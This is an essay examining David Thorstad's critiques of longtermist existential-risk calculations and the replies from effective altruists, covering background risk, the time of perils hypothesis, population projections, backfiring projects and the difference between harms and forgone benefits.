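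In the movement's defence, Olvera cites GiveWell's estimate that it has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries. Olvera also credits the movement with early funding for campaigns to build more housing and with helping to ban the pesticides most often used in suicides. The GiveWell figure comes from its models, but even Jacobin accepts that malaria nets are a better use of money than many other charities. Olvera and Jacobin disagree about AI. Olvera says that people who put the risk of extinction above 50% are a loud minority and that most AI safety work is narrow and practical, a judgement based partly on the people Olvera knows.

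In the comments on Jacobine's post, Chappell complained that critics of the movement rarely name a better use of its money and give evidence for it. That is a reasonable thing to ask of Jacobin, which says the movement has its priorities wrong. But Frances and FTX's customers don't have to propose a better charity before complaining about how people treated them.

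## How much should these harms count against the benefits?

The simplest way to count the harms is to subtract them from the benefits. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People should choose between projects by their net expected value, with every good and bad effect included.
2. Existential risk work has real costs beyond its budget, such as distraction and delay.
3. An estimate of its value should therefore include those costs.

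Thorstad states only the second step in *Blog update*. The first step fits his sympathy for maximising expected value, but the full argument is a reconstruction.

Longtermists can accept every step and still reply that the harms are too small to matter. Suppose the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion) and a project cuts the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁰ (one in ten billion). The expected benefit is 10⁶, or a million, lives. Harm equal to the loss of 10,000 lives would cancel only 1% of that benefit. But if the benefit is a thousand times smaller, or 1,000 lives, the same harm is ten times as large as the benefit. In his academic papers, Thorstad argues for reducing such estimates by factors of a thousand and more.

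### Three corrections

The 10¹⁶ figure comes from Bostrom, who imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for a billion years, with each person living for a century. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) finds three errors in such calculations.

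One mistake is to confuse cumulative risk, the risk over the whole billion years, with period risk, the risk in a single century. If the risk is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ, and a billion years is ten million centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of lasting that long is effectively zero. To raise it even to 1 in 100 million, humanity would have to cut the risk to about 2 in a million per century and keep it there, a hundred-thousandfold improvement. So a tiny cut in cumulative risk can require an enormous cut in period risk. People alive today may make their own century safer, but they have little control over the risk a million centuries from now.

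Another error is to ignore background risk, the existential risk that remains after one particular risk has been reduced. Saving humanity from a pandemic is worth less if a nuclear war is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, shows this with a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord. In the model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4 centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and 999 centuries' worth at 0.1%.

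Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and doesn't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected later ones. The project is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. If the risk is higher, the project removes more of it, but the expected future is shorter by the same proportion. So halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%.

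A constant risk of only 0.01% per century would reduce Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives to about 10¹³, the same thousandfold drop as in the illustration. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

Thorstad tests the point on a widely cited estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1%, and assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years. They had three ways of estimating how often such catastrophes happen. These are the results for one of them, with Thorstad's revisions:

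| Extinction risk per century, from all causes | When the programme reduces biological risk | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Not included (original estimate) | Every century | $18 to $50 |
| 1% | Every century | $18 to $50 |
| 1% | This century only | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20% | Every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| 20% | This century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Most of the revised figures are far worse. But governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so some would still be acceptable as public spending. The result also depends on how common biological catastrophes are. On the most pessimistic of the three estimates, the programme is still more cost-effective than the charities when the total risk is 1% per century, even if it works only in this century.

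Thorstad's remaining correction is to an assumption longtermists often make, that the human population will go on filling the space available to it. Populations shrink when women have fewer than about two children each, and the world average has fallen from over five in 1965 to about 2.3. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if that average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe, whereas MacAskill has used a figure of 50 million billion.

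Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied on the EA Forum that low fertility is unlikely to last, because families with more children make up a growing share of the population. He added that future people may want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad answers the first point by noting that birth rates are falling even in the most fertile groups, and that children often don't share their parents' views on family size. His paper leaves digital minds out of its population estimates. This is a large omission because many of the highest estimates of future value depend on them.

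Settling space would not remove the problem either. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled settlers who spread from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, longtermist spending beats global health spending if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposed instead that settlers would spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, and the threshold fell to about 0.15%.

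Even after these corrections, reducing existential risk can be worth a great deal. If a century contains ten billion lives, halving this century's risk is worth five billion lives in the simple model. A project that did harm equal to 10,000 deaths would offset that harm if it removed a millionth of this century's risk. Nobody can measure whether a particular grant does that much, so ordinary harms could determine whether some projects are worthwhile and be trivial for others.

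Estimates of the harms may need correcting too. Thorstad cites Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue that wars and famines in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. If they are right, a government that neglects those dangers because it is preoccupied with extinction also does long-term damage.

### Small chances of very high stakes

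The simple model assumes that the risk never changes. Many longtermists believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon become very low. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.001% in every century after it. Halving this century's risk is then worth 10,000 centuries of human life, compared with half a century under the simple model. Thorstad (2022) called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*.

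In *Rule high stakes in, not out* (Chappell 2025), Chappell replied that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever happens in the other 99% of cases, so a hypothesis that implies such stakes can't be dismissed for being "probably false". In the example above, a 1% credence in the time of perils is worth 100 centuries. The hypothesis would contribute more than the constant-risk model as long as its probability stayed above about 1 in 20,000. Chappell allows one exception, for cases where a similar chance of something equally terrible cancels out the good.

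A reader of Chappell's post objected that believing in a very long future also requires extreme confidence, because the risk in almost every century has to be close to zero. The reader withdrew the objection after working out that the expected length of the future is infinite even if the risk falls only in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of the century. But the reader conceded too much. If the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after and so on, humanity can expect only about 58 more centuries within the next billion years. That expected number grows without limit as the period gets longer, but extremely slowly. For the future to be long enough to outweigh everything else within a billion years, the risk would have to fall much faster.

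Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls Chappell's style of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks it gives a bold claim a useful probability without new evidence. He compares it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward from God is reason enough to believe. Critics of the wager answer that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's own example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. It would be terrible, but nobody should give it a 1% chance.

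Thorstad then argues that the time of perils hypothesis requires risk to be very high now, to fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and to stay low without exception for a million years or more. He doubts that all of this deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

His other objection is that longtermists use the same move repeatedly. On the podcast Bio(un)ethical, in an extract posted under Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, he described longtermists who say their best projects are 10 or 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) better than the alternatives. If they give up eight orders for doubts about population and nine for doubts about the time of perils, they have given up 17, which is more than the whole advantage they claimed. Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeroes".

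How well it works depends on the probabilities. If longtermists give each disputed claim a 1% chance, two such claims remove only four zeroes from their estimate. The claims may also be correlated. A civilisation with very advanced AI might both become much safer and create many digital minds, in which case multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would underestimate the future's expected size.

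Chappell answered in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works and had not tried to persuade anyone that the right figure was 1%. He also objected to the burden of proof, arguing that people start with different views of what is plausible and that Thorstad can't treat his own as the default until someone changes his mind. Thorstad replied that philosophers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he calls the arguments "inconclusive" so that readers can choose their own probabilities.

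Chappell is right that showing the time of perils is unlikely is not enough to show that existential risk work has modest value. But his point doesn't establish how likely the time of perils is, and the two philosophers barely argued about that. Mathers came closest in the same comments. He noted that people generally want to avoid disasters, so they will probably keep trying to reduce the risk, whereas nobody is working towards an eternity of carols. That is a good reason to take the time of perils more seriously than Thorstad's parody, but wanting safety is far from guaranteeing it for a million years.

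### Projects that make things worse

Large stakes can't outweigh every harm, because a project meant to reduce existential risk does astronomical harm if it raises the risk by mistake. If the earlier project, with its expected benefit of a million lives, also had a 1% chance of backfiring and raising the risk by 100 times as much as it would otherwise have cut it, its expected value would fall from a million lives to minus 10,000.

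Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue that effective altruists have paid too little attention to such cases. Effective altruists often say that the best projects do many times more good than typical ones, which means the distribution of results has a heavy tail on the good side. Kokotajlo and Oprea think the same reasons support a heavy tail on the bad side, so the worst projects may do many times more harm than ordinary failures.

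One of their reasons is that someone who starts an ambitious project may crowd out a more capable person who would otherwise have taken it on. If that person would have succeeded, the loss is as large as the success would have been. A donor who judges a type of project by its best example will miss this, and may support a type that does harm on average. Kokotajlo and Oprea add that stopping someone else's disastrous project can be one of the best things an altruist can do.

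FTX was a reminder that a plan to do good can cause very large harms that few of its supporters foresee. In existential risk work, the worrying cases include safety research that could speed up dangerous AI and surveillance that could help a tyrant stay in power permanently. Thorstad's corrections imply a smaller future, which shrinks these harms and the benefits by the same factor, so the harms don't become more important relative to the benefits. Ordinary harms such as delayed medicines do become more important, because they stay the same size while the benefits shrink.

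### Harm or forgone benefit

Some of the costs in Thorstad's series may not be harms in the strict sense. A donor who funds an AI safety lab instead of bednets fails to help some children, but leaves them no worse off than if the donor had never existed. Constant surveillance, by contrast, makes the people being watched worse off than they would otherwise be. Delay can be a failure to help, as when a company decides to wait, or a harm, as when a government bans a finished medicine that others are willing to sell to patients.

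In *Risky Giving*, Theron Pummer explains why this difference matters to some moral views. Consequentialists allow people to impose risks on others whenever doing so is likely to be best overall. Many non-consequentialists think that harming someone is worse than failing to help them, and that a benefit to one person doesn't simply cancel a harm to another.

Pummer imagines 100 people with an illness that each has a 20% chance of surviving. Drug X raises that chance to 80%, after allowing for a side effect that might kill them. Drug Y raises it to 90%, but the only way to deliver it is through a water supply shared with 100 healthy people, each of whom then has a 10% chance of dying. Both drugs save a net 60 lives on average. Drug X is easier to justify, because the people who bear the risk are the people it helps. Pummer doesn't rule out drug Y in every case, but thinks the overall benefit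 has to be greater when the risk to bystanders is larger.

On this view, surveillance would need a stronger justification than distraction. Surveillance might protect the people it watches, which makes it partly like drug X, but political dissidents would be harmed much more than most people. The objection can apply even when the benefits are astronomical. As Thorstad sets it out, Greaves and MacAskill's argument that people ought to act on longtermism covers only choices with no serious moral constraints against the best option.

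In a pure cost-benefit sum, none of this matters, because a life lost and a life not saved count the same. The danger there is counting the same lives twice. Suppose that $1 billion would save 200,000 lives through malaria charities, at $5,000 each, or 300,000 expected lives through existential risk work. The existential risk work is better by 100,000 lives. A critic who then subtracts the 200,000 lives again, as the harm of distraction, gets minus 100,000 and wrongly concludes that the existential risk work is worse. Thorstad's plan to cover both opportunity cost and distraction makes this mistake easy to make. Diverting regulators' attention is a separate harm, because no charity's budget includes that attention.

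### Replies to Thorstad's papers

Several readers have complained that the organisations with most at stake have not answered these arguments. mhendric, commenting on *Blog update*, felt that leading organisations had briefly acknowledged the papers and then ignored them. The commenter also knew of no new numerical estimates that accounted for background risk. In May 2025, Mathers asked on the EA Forum whether any leading organisation had officially replied, mentioning Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had turned its focus to AI. Elsewhere Mathers called the apparent neglect "disturbing", but also thought that Thorstad sometimes pushes his points too far.

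No organisation replied to the question, but individuals did. A commenter called trammell, who knows Thorstad, claimed that earlier work had refuted every important argument in the papers before Thorstad wrote them. His main example was "The Scope of Longtermism", in which Thorstad argues that the far future should settle fewer decisions than longtermists think. Thorstad grants that an early programme to track asteroids was worth funding for its long-term benefits. But trammell wrote that anyone can donate a dollar to asteroid tracking today, and that if this does more good than donating it to the best health charity, longtermism applies to every decision about where to donate.

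Karthik Tadepalli objected that longtermists mostly fund AI safety rather than asteroid tracking. Predictions about AI safety are much less reliable, he argued, so a defence based on asteroids doesn't cover most of their work. Trammell answered that he was defending only the general claim. His point is a fair reply to that one paper, but it doesn't address the three corrections. Other commenters responded to those by citing Carl Shulman's argument that risk could fall to a very low level, and a wider set of models from the research group Rethink Priorities.

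Trammell also explained the lack of replies. Philosophers who knew the earlier work saw little new in the papers at first. By the time a reply seemed worthwhile, most of the small group who had developed the case for longtermism had moved on to questions about AI.

Individuals have also replied. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a doomed humanity could create immense value before it dies out, and that any chance of infinite value outweighs everything else for someone who accepts fanaticism. *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers the papers well worth reading but concludes that their argument fails.

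Thorstad himself has fewer complaints about his reception. He has written that effective altruists respond to critics with more openness and tolerance than many other communities he belongs to, and his post *Getting it right (Part 4)* lists criticism among the things they do admirably. But he recalls that Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of its reports and did not always act on the unenthusiastic ones. If a funder takes a criticism seriously but doesn't publish an answer, outsiders can't tell whether its estimates allow for background risk.
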